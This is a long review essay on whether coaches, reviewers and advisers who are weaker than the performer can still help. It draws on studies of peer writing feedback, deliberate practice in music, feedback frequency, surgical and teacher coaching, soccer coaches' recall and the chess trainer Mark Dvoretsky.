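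In *Does matching peers at finer‑grained levels of prior performance enhance gains*, Zong and Schunn (2023) conclude from earlier research that weaker reviewers tend to ignore difficult problems or offer no solution, rather than give incorrect advice. If so, their advice has a low recovery rate but also a low disruption rate, which makes it fairly safe even for a good writer.

Patchan and Schunn had no group of writers who revised without comments, so some of the benefit may have come from working on the draft again. They also split the class into only two levels of ability. Many students are near the middle, so a "stronger" writer and a "weaker" reviewer could be almost equal. Zong and Schunn used four levels, with data from three large biology courses, and measured how students' work changed over later assignments. Feedback from students at the same level helped everyone except the very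 weakest. This suggests that a large gap in ability may matter more than the earlier experiment implies, but the two studies also measured different outcomes, and improving one draft is easier than becoming a better writer.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, used artificial advisers to control the accuracy gap between adviser and participant exactly. In two experiments, 89 people watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second and judged the direction of the dots that moved together. Answers within 10 degrees of the true direction counted as correct. Participants then saw an adviser's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction. The program set one adviser's accuracy 20 percentage points below the participant's, set another's 20 points above, and matched the rest to the participant's.

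On average, the less accurate adviser neither helped nor harmed. An adviser as accurate as the participant helped, and the combined answer was better than either alone, presumably because the two made different mistakes. The more accurate adviser raised accuracy by 16 points in the first experiment and 17 in the second.

An average change of zero could mean that participants ignored the less accurate adviser, or that its advice corrected as many answers as it spoiled. Zonca and colleagues ranked participants by how close they came to making the best possible use of each piece of advice. With the less accurate adviser, the top third gained 7 points and the bottom third lost 4. The top third also tended to be better at judging when their own answers were right.

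Some of that 7-point gain is probably luck. The researchers formed the thirds afterwards, partly from the same answers, and the weak adviser had little to contribute in the first experiment, where even the calculated best use of the advice was only about one point better than the participants' average.

The adviser was also giving a second opinion more than coaching, because it answered the same question and never pointed out what the participant had missed. The participants were right less than half the time before seeing any advice, so the adviser had many more mistakes to correct than it would have had with experts.

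## Teachers and feedback in deliberate practice

In the word-game experiments, an adviser could help a stranger only through one short text. A violin teacher may see the same student every week for years, and the teacher's greatest influence is on what the student does between lessons. The best-known theory of expertise treats the teacher's planning of this practice as essential.

### What the teacher supplies

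Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, argued that people become experts through years of deliberate practice, or activities designed specifically to improve performance. They contrasted it with play, which people do for enjoyment, and with work, where mistakes have serious consequences and people therefore keep to methods they trust. A batter may get only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour baseball game, with one or two relevant to a particular weakness, but could face several hundred in three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher.

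Someone has to direct deliberate practice, and Ericsson and colleagues gave this job to a teacher. The teacher finds out what is holding the student back, chooses an exercise to address it, explains what a good result would be and comments on the student's attempts. The teacher also decides when the student is ready for something harder. Individual lessons are expensive, so the student does most of the practice alone.

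In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) describe deliberate practice in music. The student has to imagine how a passage should sound, play it, hear how the result differs from the goal and try again. At the next lesson, the teacher helps the student notice the differences that remain and sets a new goal. Part of the teacher's job is therefore to train the student's ear, so the student can catch the same errors between lessons.

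Much practice can be wasted without a good method. Ericsson and colleagues describe experiments in which people practised remembering strings of digits. One person kept repeating the digits and hardly improved, while another discovered an efficient way to organise them for recall and improved by more than 1,000%. Later experimenters told people which strategies to use, and these people also reached exceptional levels after long practice.

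A teacher may also need to limit practice. The training studies that Ericsson and colleagues reviewed showed essentially no benefit from practising more than four hours a day, but Dorothy DeLay expected five from her teenage violinists.

### The Berlin violinists

To test the theory, Ericsson and colleagues studied 30 violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Their professors had nominated ten of them as potential international soloists. Another ten were good violinists from the same department, and the last ten came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since they took up the violin.

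By the age of 18, the best students had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good students for 5,301 and the future music teachers for 3,420. Ten middle-aged members of two leading Berlin orchestras gave estimates averaging 7,336 hours, almost the same as the best students. Malcolm Gladwell later cited the study to support the "10,000-hour rule", but Ericsson and Harwell reject the idea of a magic number. Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours.

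When Ericsson and colleagues compared the students' estimates of their practice in a typical current week with their diaries, the estimates were about five hours too high, although the error was similar in every group. The study also could not show that practice caused the differences in skill. It was not designed to test the alternative that talented children practise more because they succeed and enjoy the praise.

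The study provides even less evidence about teachers. Each student had had about four violin teachers, the number did not differ systematically between the groups, and nobody measured what those teachers did. The practice hours include all the time students practiced alone, including any practice they planned themselves.

### How much do practice hours explain?

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined the results of 88 studies that related amounts of practice to performance. They reported the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.5, for example, means that practice statistically accounts for 25% of the variation between people. Ericsson and Harwell report that practice explained 26% of the variance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions.

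In a second meta-analysis, published in 2016, Macnamara and colleagues looked more closely at sports. Practice helped explain differences among athletes at club, local and state level, but did not reliably do so at national level and above.

Ericsson and Harwell object that both analyses defined deliberate practice too broadly. Macnamara and colleagues counted any structured activity meant to improve performance, including lectures for nursing students and group training for soccer teams. In one study, international-level athletes reported eight times as many hours of individual coaching as state-level athletes, who spent nearly twice as long watching their sport on television. The meta-analysis combined these activities, and a total that includes television could easily hide a benefit from coaching. The eightfold difference doesn't prove that the coaching worked, though, since better athletes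 find it easier to get a coach.

They also give a statistical reason for the weak result among elite athletes. If everyone in a sample has practised a great deal, practice will predict little about their performance, just as height predicts less about performance among professional basketball players than among the general public. The weak result is therefore not good evidence that elite athletes could have managed without practice. But a coach of an elite athlete wants to know what would give that athlete an advantage over others at the same level, and total hours of practice do not seem to be the answer.

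Ericsson and Harwell then reanalysed the 2014 data. They kept only results in which people had repeatedly shown superior performance, the practice was aimed at that performance, and people practised alone or under individual supervision. Only 14 results met these criteria. Their average correlation between practice and performance was 0.54, which means practice explained 29% of the variance in performance.

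They raised this to 61% by allowing for errors of measurement. The correction divides the variance explained by the reliability of both measures, which they put at 0.6 for remembered practice and 0.8 for performance:

0.292 / (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.61

The 0.6 is a judgment about how well people remember practice from many years ago. If the true figure were 0.8, the result would be 46%, so the higher estimate depends heavily on a figure nobody has measured directly.

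### Is a teacher necessary?

The same reanalysis offers a rare comparison of practice with and without a teacher. Ericsson and Harwell now reserve the term deliberate practice for individual practice under a teacher's guidance, and use purposeful practice for practice that people design for themselves. The correlation with performance was 0.56 for deliberate practice and 0.51 for purposeful practice. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few results, the analysis could have missed a modest advantage for teachers.

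Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the Berlin study with 39 violinists in Cleveland, Ohio, and asked directly about teachers. Professors at the Cleveland Institute of Music, a leading conservatory, nominated students for the "best" and "good" groups, and the least accomplished group came from a neighbouring university. The Berlin interviewers had probably known each student's group and could have unintentionally influenced the answers. The Cleveland interviewers did not know the students' groups, and the students did not know that the study compared groups.

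Each student estimated their hours of practicing alone, then their hours on activities a teacher had designed. The table gives average totals by age 18.

| Group | Practice alone, Berlin | Practice alone, Cleveland | Teacher-designed practice, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Least accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,799 |

As in Berlin, the least accomplished Cleveland students had practised much less than the others, but the best had not practised more than the good. Most of the best students had practised alone for less time than the good students had on average. Time spent practising alone explained 26% of the variance in skill, whereas Macnamara and Maitra calculated 48% for Berlin. The Cleveland students had entered many more competitions than the Berlin students, so they may have been better players overall, at a level where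 additional hours matter less.

Teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance, slightly less than all solitary practice did. The students also rated it slightly less relevant to their improvement, at 9.4 out of 10 against 9.9. Macnamara and Maitra conclude that there is no evidence that practice designed by a teacher is more relevant to improvement than practice designed by the performer.

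That conclusion needs qualifying because the two kinds of practice in the study overlapped. Exercises that a student did alone on a teacher's instructions counted towards both totals, which is partly why the totals were strongly correlated (0.72). Students in every group had also had several teachers, five on average, so a student who plans their own practice at 20 may be applying what a teacher taught them at 12. The results suggest that advanced students can plan much of their own practice, but do not show how they would have developed without teachers.

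Beginners seem less able to practise effectively without a teacher. Ericsson and Harwell describe video recordings of children aged 7 to 9 practising an instrument alone. The children did not recognise their mistakes and played through the piece a few times with essentially no improvement. A teacher can point out the mistakes that these children cannot yet recognise themselves. More advanced students make fewer mistakes of this kind for a teacher to find.

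Part of the disagreement is about the definition of deliberate practice. Macnamara and Maitra quote several papers in which Ericsson says that a teacher must design or supervise it, and several others in which he says that performers can design it themselves. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, replied that his critics had misinterpreted the concept. But defining deliberate practice as requiring a teacher does not show whether practice without one works any less well. A proper test would randomly assign similar students to practise on a teacher's plan or their own, and none of these studies did so.

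The evidence also leaves open how good a teacher has to be at the skill itself. Ericsson and Harwell require a "well-qualified" teacher, which they define as someone who can judge what a particular student could improve before the next lesson, recommend methods known to work and explain the goal. They do not require the teacher to play better than the student. None of the studies compared teachers by their own ability. According to research that Ericsson and colleagues cite, international-level pianists made considerable efforts to find the very best teachers, but a great teacher may be a mediocre performer.

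The original theory describes a final phase of development in which some performers go beyond what their teachers know and contribute something new to their field. Teachers can draw on a long tradition of exercises and standards until a performer reaches this phase, but then nobody has an exercise ready for the next improvement, and the theory gives little guidance on what a coach should do.

### Why feedback sometimes lowers performance

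Comments on a student's attempts can also do harm. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 results from studies in which people were told how well they had done a task. Feedback raised performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance.

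Some small experiments will show a loss by chance even when feedback helps, but Kluger and DeNisi concluded that chance could not explain all of the losses. They also could not explain the losses by whether the feedback was positive or negative. Their figure counts interventions that made a group do worse on average, not single attempts, so it is not a disruption rate.

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that feedback changes whether people pay attention to the details of the task, how hard to try, or themselves. They found that feedback became less effective as attention moved away from the task and towards the self. A violinist who hears that her second note was flat will probably think about the note. If she hears instead that she is falling behind the other students, she may think about whether she has any talent, which won't help her correct the note.

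The evidence for this explanation comes largely from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. The effects also varied with the type of task, for reasons that were still poorly understood. In a later article, Kluger and DeNisi emphasise the gap between a person's performance and the standard they are trying to meet. Someone who learns they have fallen short may try harder, but they may also lower the standard or decide the feedback is wrong.

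If this explanation is right, a coach can reduce the risk of harm by commenting on the work rather than the person. Doing so takes no special skill at the task, but a weak coach may find it harder to say something specific and may offer praise instead, as Patchan and Schunn's weaker reviewers tended to. Praise feels safe, but it may draw the writer's attention to their own ability without giving them anything to fix.

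### Can accurate feedback come too often?

According to the guidance hypothesis in research on movement learning (Salmoni and colleagues, 1984), feedback after every attempt helps during practice but makes people perform worse later than if they had received it less often. The usual explanation is that learners come to depend on the feedback and do not learn to judge their own movements. A coach who watched only the practice sessions would then wrongly conclude that constant feedback was helping them learn.

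In a typical experiment, everyone practises the same unfamiliar movement, but some people receive feedback after every attempt and others after only some. The researchers test them again later, often after about a day. In Winstein and Schmidt's version, people learned to move a lever in a set pattern, and those who had received less frequent feedback remembered the movement better.

Later experiments have not agreed. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (2024), young adults practised a balance task with feedback after 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of attempts. Only the 67% group improved, both immediately after practice and at the later test. The paper presents this as support for the guidance hypothesis, but the result fits poorly because the 33% group should have depended on feedback even less, and it did not improve. No group improved on a second balance task.

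*More Feedback Is Better than Less* (2016) reports the opposite result for an arm movement that required coordinating several joints. People who received sound feedback on every attempt remembered the movement better than those who received it on half. The researchers suggest that the task was more complex than the simple laboratory tasks behind the guidance hypothesis. Earlier experiments with a ski simulator and a soccer throw-in had also favoured frequent feedback.

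Complexity cannot be the whole explanation, because *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* reports better results with less feedback. Bandwidth feedback means that the coach comments only when an error is large enough to matter. Both groups made fewer errors during practice, but those who received less feedback did better in later tests. The benefit could come from choosing the right errors to correct, not just from commenting less often.

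Experiments that cut the frequency of feedback have a related problem. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) distinguish the total number of times a learner receives feedback from the proportion of attempts that receive it. If two groups make 100 attempts each, and one gets feedback on every attempt while the other gets it on half, the second group gets 50 fewer pieces of feedback and more chances to judge for itself. The extra independence might help while the missing feedback hurts, and the balance could differ by task.

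Together, the experiments give the hypothesis little support. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 75 comparisons from 61 papers, with 2,228 participants. They found that less frequent feedback had no significant effect on performance during practice, soon afterwards or at a delayed test. They also found no sign of the predicted reversal, in which constant feedback helps at first but later hurts. The preregistered *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* also reports no significant change between the immediate and delayed tests. It draws on much the same experiments, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

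These results leave open whether the frequency of feedback matters. The comparisons had about 30 participants each, or 15 per group if there were two groups, and an experiment that small would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation. McKay and colleagues conclude that strong evidence is lacking in either direction. The textbook rule that coaches should hold back their comments therefore has much weaker support than its reputation suggests.

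A coach can also let learners make some decisions about their practice, such as when to get feedback. McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) examined experiments in which learners controlled some part of their practice. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated a benefit of only 0.11 standard deviations, and their other checks also gave very small estimates. Giving learners control probably does little for how fast they learn a movement, but it does not seem to do much harm either, so a coach can leave some of these decisions to the performer.

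### What the coach needs to be able to do

In *Expert coaches facilitate effective deliberate practice*, a short note on learning, Matuschak argues that coaches usually have to be former expert practitioners, because they often have to invent new exercises and this takes extensive personal experience of practice. This is plausible, especially in a field with few established methods. But a coach can have that experience without having reached the top. A violinist who worked seriously for 15 years and never became a soloist has plenty of it, and may have tried more ways of fixing a stubborn fault than a gifted player who never had the fault.

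A coach can also learn an exercise from someone else. Once researchers knew which strategies improved memory for digits, they could teach those strategies to other people, and the instructor did not need an exceptional memory. Centuries of violin teaching have produced a similar collection of methods. The coach then has to choose among them, which requires knowing how the student plays and what each exercise does.

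A coach doesn't need playing ability to find a weakness that shows up in a record. A baseball coach can count how often a batter misses each type of pitch. Bad decisions are harder to spot, because the coach has to know that a better one was available. A music teacher who cannot hear that a phrase is dull will not choose to work on it, however many exercises they know.

Feedback also does not have to come from a stronger performer. In the arm-movement experiment, a sound signal was enough to help people learn, and a runner can use a stopwatch to check whether a change of technique has worked. Where there is no such measure, the coach has to judge the performance but does not have to be able to reproduce it.

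Setting the standard is the hardest part for a weaker coach. A teacher who cannot demonstrate a concerto can still use a recording, as long as the student is trying to reach a level that others have reached. But a leading soloist has to find an interpretation that nobody has recorded. The teacher may recognise it on hearing it, but cannot describe it in advance or design an exercise to produce it.

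## Observers of experienced surgeons and teachers

A coach who cannot demonstrate a task or design an exercise for it can still watch someone do it. Robert Osteen, the retired surgeon in Gawande's essay, began by only watching. He stood on a step stool a few feet from the operating table and silently took notes while Gawande removed a cancerous thyroid gland. Gawande had done this operation about a thousand times, while Osteen had rarely done it because he had specialised in tumours of other organs.

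The operation went well, but Osteen had a long list of observations. Gawande had draped the patient in a way that suited himself but hemmed in the assistant across the table, who struggled to pull the wound upward. The drapes also kept a medical student too far away to help. The operating light had drifted out of the wound, and Gawande had worked by reflected light for about half an hour without realising it. His magnifying glasses restricted his peripheral vision, so he had missed a problem with the patient's blood pressure. He wrote that the twenty-minute discussion afterwards gave him more to work on than he had had in the past five years.

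Osteen had much less experience with this operation than Gawande, but he was one of the surgeons Gawande had most hoped to emulate. Osteen's success is therefore evidence about what one expert can see in another's work, but little evidence about what a novice would have seen.

Some of Osteen's observations didn't depend on his skill, though. The anaesthetist was already monitoring the blood pressure, and the assistant could presumably feel that he had no room for his arm. The Center for Health Journalism's *Atul Gawande Does It Again* criticises Gawande for overlooking what the people around him could contribute. This is a fair point, but those people were busy with their own jobs, and junior staff may hesitate to criticise the surgeon in charge. Osteen had nothing else to do, and Gawande had asked him for criticism.

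In a later operation, Gawande tried to remove a large adrenal tumour through small incisions, caused bleeding he could not see, and had to open the patient's abdomen. Osteen was not sure what Gawande should have done differently, but he had noticed that Gawande had trouble holding the tissue taut. When Gawande thought about this, he realised he could have switched to open surgery earlier, and he came up with a manoeuvre that might have worked. Patchan and Schunn suggested that strong writers can similarly find their own solutions to problems that weak reviewers point out.

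Gawande's complication rate fell after he began working with Osteen, but he wrote that it was too soon to rule out chance. He had also started watching colleagues operate, so even if the improvement was real, Osteen's coaching may not explain all of it.

### Trials with surgical trainees

Randomised trials provide better evidence that coaching improves surgery, but nearly all of them pair trainees with stronger coaches. In *Comprehensive Surgical Coaching Enhances Surgical Skill in the Operating Room* (2015), Bonrath, Dedy and colleagues randomly assigned 20 surgical trainees to conventional training or coaching, and 18 finished. Expert coaches analysed the trainees' performance, discussed it with them and demonstrated better technique.

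Assessors watched videos of each trainee's first and last recorded operations without knowing who had been coached. In the last operation, the coached trainees made a median of 10 technical errors, against 18 for the others. Their median skill score was also higher, at 3.90 against 3.60. The trial did not measure whether patients did better. It also cannot show how much observation alone helped, because the coached trainees received demonstrations and extra teaching as well.

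*Video Killed the Radio Star* (Anderson, Gillanders and colleagues, 2025) combined this trial with 14 others in which an expert reviewed a video of the performer's work. The 382 participants were all trainees or students, and 11 of the 15 trials used simulated operations. Coaching raised final scores by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move a typical trainee to about the 76th percentile. Only one trial had more than 50 participants.

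Better technique may not lead to measurably safer operations. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied 18 inexperienced surgeons in *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance*. Each surgeon removed five gallbladders through small incisions. After each operation, half of them discussed it with a senior surgeon, who used a report an AI system produced from the video. The others studied alone.

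One aim was to get a clear view of the anatomy before cutting, which reduces the risk of injuring the bile duct. The number of surgeons who achieved this rose from one of nine to seven of nine in the coached group, and from none to one in the other group. However, the groups had almost the same number of adverse events in their final operations, 15 with coaching and 16 without. Nine operations per group are far too few to detect a change in how often a rare injury such as bile duct damage occurs, so the better view may still matter.

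### Coaching for qualified surgeons

Qualified surgeons probably have less to gain, since they have already corrected many of the faults that coaches find in trainees. Between October 2015 and February 2018, a programme in Michigan offered coaching to surgeons who perform weight-loss operations. *Can You Teach an Old Surgeon New Tricks?* (The Communicator, 2017) quotes one of the organisers, who said that a surgeon would review a video of an operation alongside one of the best performers in the state. The coaches were therefore generally stronger than the surgeons they coached.

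The Michigan programme is one of the few that tracked patient outcomes. Complications among the coached surgeons' patients fell by 9%, after adjusting for how ill the patients were, but the margin of error runs from a 36% fall to a 17% rise. This is not evidence that coaching made operations safer, but it does not rule out a substantial benefit. Operations became about 14 minutes shorter for the coached surgeons and changed little for everyone else. Most surgeons liked the programme, and many said they had changed how they worked.

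Peer coaching, in which the coach is roughly the performer's equal, has produced mixed results. In one programme, surgeons' average technical skill ratings over three coaching sessions were 4.39, 4.52 and 4.44 out of 5, which is no real change. The ratings could have missed a small improvement because they were already near the top of the scale. The surgeons still reported that the coaching had a large effect on how they cared for patients.

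Granchi (2022), in *Improving the Non-Technical Skills of Surgeons in the Outpatient Clinic*, reports a clearer gain in a different skill. Twelve surgeons in Adelaide let cameras record their conversations with patients, then watched the recordings with senior surgeons. Four assessors scored the conversations without knowing how many coaching sessions had come before each recording. The average score rose by 0.46 points after one session and by 0.61 after two.

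The study had no group without coaching, so the surgeons may have improved partly because they got used to the cameras or knew that someone would score them. The assessors' average scores ranged from 2.68 to 4.74, a much larger difference than the surgeons' improvement. The two psychologists gave lower scores than the two surgeons who served as assessors. Someone from outside the profession may notice faults that surgeons have come to accept, or may have stricter standards.

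Only one of these programmes used a coach who was clearly weaker at surgery. Obuseh, Anton and colleagues (2024), in *Development and application of a non-technical skills coaching intervention framework for surgeons*, tested coaching by a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with each other and with equipment. Five experienced surgeons who operate with robots each had one session by video call. The coach played short clips of the surgeon's own operation and asked what had gone well and what could improve, before offering any other view of events.

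A panel rated each surgeon on a scale from 1 to 4 during one operation before the session and one after it. Situation awareness (knowing what is happening in the room) rose from 3.53 to 3.93, and leadership rose from 3.53 to 3.80. Communication hardly changed. Decision-making stayed at 3.93, already too close to the maximum for any coach to raise it much.

These results are encouraging but weak. Five surgeons are too few for a statistical test, there was no control group, and the coach was also one of the raters. The coaching drew on the panel's ratings, and some panel members had clinical training. The pilot is therefore better evidence that a non-surgeon can deliver useful observations than that a non-surgeon can make all of them alone.

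### Coaching for teachers

Researchers have tested coaching on many more teachers than surgeons. *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement* (Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, 2018) combined 60 studies designed to measure cause and effect. Coaching improved teaching quality by 0.49 standard deviations and pupils' results by 0.18, enough to move a typical teacher to about the 69th percentile and a typical pupil to about the 57th. According to a summary of the work by Kraft and colleagues, the effect on teaching is larger than the difference between new and veteran teachers.

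The effect on pupils may be smaller because their results also depend on things the teacher does not control. Observers may also score teachers on the same practices the coach recommended, which would make coaching look effective even if those practices do little for learning. Much of the evidence comes from the teaching of reading and writing, so the benefit could differ in other subjects.

Large programmes had much smaller effects than small ones. Fordham Institute's *How well does teacher coaching work as a professional development model* quotes Kraft and colleagues' suggestion that coaching may work best with a small group of expert coaches and willing teachers. A large programme has to recruit more coaches and may have to include teachers who do not want coaching. Gawande describes teachers who saw no need for it, and others who feared that coaches would report them to the principal.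 If a shortage of good coaches explains the smaller effects, the coach's ability matters a great deal, but that ability need not be skill at teaching the same subject.

Gawande watched two coaches help Jennie Critzer, who had taught mathematics at a Virginia middle school for ten years. One coach was a high-school history teacher, and the other had spent the previous seven years as a technology specialist. The school district had chosen its coaches for their skill with people and trained them to observe lessons.

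After watching Critzer teach algebra, Gawande could not see how she could have done better. The coaches had noticed that at least four of the twenty pupils seemed lost and that many pairs struggled to talk about the mathematics, especially when a boy worked with a girl. They asked Critzer how she could get the pupils to talk more. Nobody had an answer at first, but then one coach suggested writing key terms such as "factoring" on the board. Critzer liked the idea, although Gawande does not report whether it worked.

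Gawande and the coaches both watched the lesson from the outside, but the coaches noticed more because they knew to watch the pupils as well as the teacher. They did not need to teach algebra better than Critzer to do this.

### How much of a match do coaches remember?

Memory limits how much of a performance a coach can accurately discuss afterwards. In 1986, Ian Franks and Gary Miller showed people a soccer match and then asked them about its main events. They answered 42% of the questions correctly. Laird and Waters, who reproduce the original scores in *Eyewitness Recollection of Sport Coaches*, describe the participants as physical education students with no experience of soccer. Later writers often describe them as coaches, and Franks himself has written that international-level coaches recalled only 30% of the key factors in a match.

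Laird and Waters gave the same type of questionnaire to eight qualified coaches, who watched 45 minutes of a Scottish league match. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Subject of the questions | Students, 1986 | Qualified coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | 35 | 32.5 |
| Shots | 55 | 95 |
| Passing | 27 | 70 |
| Set pieces | 71 | 60 |
| Crosses | 32 | 37.5 |
| Goalkeeper contact | 33 | 60 |
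| Average | 42 | 59.2 |

Laird and Waters conclude that familiarity with the sport improves recall, but the coaches watched a different match and could take notes, which might account for much of the difference. Also, the three coaches with one year of experience answered 71% of the questions correctly, while the other five, who had more experience, answered 52%. With only eight people this could be luck, but it gives no reason to think that years of coaching improve memory for a match.

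More experienced groups did no better in other studies. In *The observational analysis of elite coaches within youth soccer* (2016), six elite youth coaches assessed individual players' passes, shots, tackles and other actions. Their average accuracy was 38.8%, with 78.6% for successful shots but only 29.9% for passing. Coaches may remember shots better because shots are rare and exciting, but a player's habits are more likely to show in the passes.

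Recall can improve with training. Miller (1989), in *Observational accuracy in sport*, tested 36 soccer coaches on 15 minutes of video. On average, they remembered no more than 40% of the information about how goals were scored, and no more than 20% about the events leading to shots and missed chances. Miller then randomly assigned them to three groups that watched the same extracts from professional matches. Miller told one group which events to look for, and its recall improved the most.

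These tests may understate coaches' ability, because a coach does not need to remember every cross to see that a defender is standing in the wrong place. When soccer coaches thought aloud during a match they were watching, the skilled ones evaluated tactics and planned what to change, while the less skilled mostly followed the action. The skilled coaches also made better decisions at half-time. Still, a coach who remembers only a fifth of the chances may be basing advice on an unrepresentative sample.

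### What video adds

With a recording, a coach and performer don't have to rely on memory. They can look at the same moment together and argue about what it means without first having to agree on what happened. Gawande and Osteen once reviewed a thyroid operation using pictures from the operating light, a camera showing the whole room and the anaesthetist's monitor. The recording let them measure how long Gawande took to notice that the light had drifted out of the wound again. It was four minutes this time, instead of half an hour.

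In surgical trials, Anderson and colleagues found that trainees who reviewed a video with an expert scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than trainees who received individual feedback without video. But in one of the trials, both groups had a coaching session and only one group had a recording, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

A recording might also replace the coach, since it gives performers an outside view of themselves. In one trial that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, 71 medical students practised stitching artificial skin. Half then spent 20 minutes reviewing their video with an expert, while the others spent the same time alone with their own video and one of an expert at work. The coached students improved more, but the difference was not significant. An earlier trial with 29 orthopaedic trainees also found no significant difference between video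 with a coach, video alone and no specific feedback.

Stitching is a simple task, and the students had an expert's stitches to compare with their own. Performers at the top of their field often have no such model. Itzhak Perlman told Gawande that he does not always trust his reaction to recordings of his playing. Sometimes he thinks a passage sounds awful and later decides he was wrong. A recording lets him listen without the distraction of playing, but he still has to judge what he hears, and his wife's ear remains useful for that.

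### What takes a trained eye

An untrained observer could have told Gawande that the light had moved, once someone had explained where it should point. The same person could time each stage of an operation or count the pupils who say nothing in a lesson. Anyone can see a raised elbow, but Osteen's remark about it drew on his knowledge that it reduces precision and usually means the surgeon is standing in the wrong place or holding the wrong instrument. He and Gawande also needed to know the anatomy to decide that Gawande should look for the parathyroid glands earlier in thyroid operations, to reduce a 2% rate of permanent injury to them.

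Overall judgments of skill also seem to need expertise when the task is complex. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) asked 149 members of the public to rate videos of simulated prostate removals. The 15 surgeons in the videos were novices, experienced robotic surgeons who had never done this operation, or specialists in it. The public's ratings separated the novices from the specialists on only one of three parts of the operation. In 49% of ratings for novices and 52% for specialists, the raters said they would trust the surgeon to operate on them.

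Two experienced surgeons could tell the novices from the specialists, but could not reliably tell either group from the one in between. The surgeons had practised scoring together beforehand and the public had not, so some of their advantage may come from that practice. The task also matters. In earlier studies of basic exercises, such as moving pegs with surgical instruments, members of the public consistently identified the best and worst performers.

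But Franks found that experienced gymnastics coaches were not significantly better than novices at detecting real differences between pairs of handsprings, and they reported many more differences that did not exist. They were also very confident, even when they were wrong. Franks speculates that training leads coaches to look for errors and report them even when there are none. Such false alarms would raise the disruption rate if the gymnast acted on them, and a gymnast may find it hard to ignore a confident, experienced coach.

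Expert observers may be least reliable when the performer is doing something new. Gawande recalls that Dick Fosbury's coaches wanted him to clear the high-jump bar face down, as other jumpers did. Fosbury preferred to go over head first on his back, and won the 1968 Olympic gold medal that way.

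## Chess trainers who are weaker than their students

Chess trainers and their students usually have ratings on the same scale, so it is easy to measure how much weaker a trainer is than a student. The studies of surgeons and teachers did not measure this difference between the observer and the person observed.

### What a rating gap means

The Elo system predicts a player's score in a game using only the difference between the two players' ratings, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half a point. A player's rating rises when they score more than predicted and falls when they score less.

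If a trainer's rating is D points below the student's, the trainer's expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A trainer rated 200 Elo points below a student has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(200/400)), or about 24%. Over 100 games, the trainer might win 4, draw 40 and lose 56, with each draw counting as half a point. The expected score is 36% for a gap of 100 points, 15% for 300 and 9% for 400.

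A trainer who would score 24% against a student would probably still agree with the student about most moves. A game may last 40 moves, and one serious mistake can decide it, so the gap in judging a single position can be much smaller than the gap in results.

### Mark Dvoretsky's positions

The Russian trainer Mark Dvoretsky coached leading grandmasters but never became one himself. He was an international master, the next title down. Grandmasters usually have ratings above 2500 and international masters above 2400 (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007, *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*).

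Dvoretsky was a stronger player than his title suggests. His rating reached 2540 in January 1976, making him 37th in the world, before he gave up his playing career to train others. The Association of Chess Professionals' *Mark Dvoretsky (1947-2016)* lists three early students who became world junior champion: Valery Chekhov in 1975, Artur Jussupow in 1977 and Sergey Dolmatov in 1978. Dvoretsky was probably still as strong as these juniors when he began teaching them, so their championships are not good evidence about weaker coaches.

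Jussupow later overtook him. He was third in the world in 1986, reached the semi-finals of the Candidates matches (which decide who challenges the world champion) three times, and had a peak rating of 2680 in 1995. Based on their peak ratings, Dvoretsky's expected score against Jussupow was 31%. *Famous Trainer Mark Dvoretsky Dies At 68* reports that Jussupow credited Dvoretsky for his rise, although he was also perhaps Dvoretsky's closest friend.

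Dvoretsky's main tool was a collection of thousands of positions, which he sorted by the skill they exercised. One set was for practising "intermediate moves", where a player interrupts an expected sequence, such as an exchange of pieces, with a more urgent move. He could then match exercises to a student's recurring errors. A player who kept missing intermediate moves could work through dozens of examples in a row.

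According to the same obituary, the positions were so good because many strong players had looked at them over the years and suggested refinements. The collection therefore contained more chess knowledge than Dvoretsky could have produced alone. When he gave a position to a new student, he could draw on what earlier students, some of them better players than he was, had found in it.

ChessBase's *R.I.P.: Mark Dvoretsky (9.12.1947 to 26.09.2016)* describes how Dvoretsky also played practice games against his students from selected positions, and often surprised them by winning the same position as White and then as Black. He presumably won partly because he knew these positions much better than they did. A trainer who would lose most ordinary games to a student can still be the better player in a few positions he has studied for years, and he chooses those for the lesson.

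Another skill in the collection was prophylaxis, which means preventing the opponent's plans. A trainer can encourage it by asking what the opponent would play if it were their turn. This is prompting, because a grandmaster can usually work out the answer and the difficulty is remembering to ask. The trainer doesn't have to know the answer, and a stronger student may well find a better one than the trainer's. If the trainer asks often enough, the student may start asking without being reminded.

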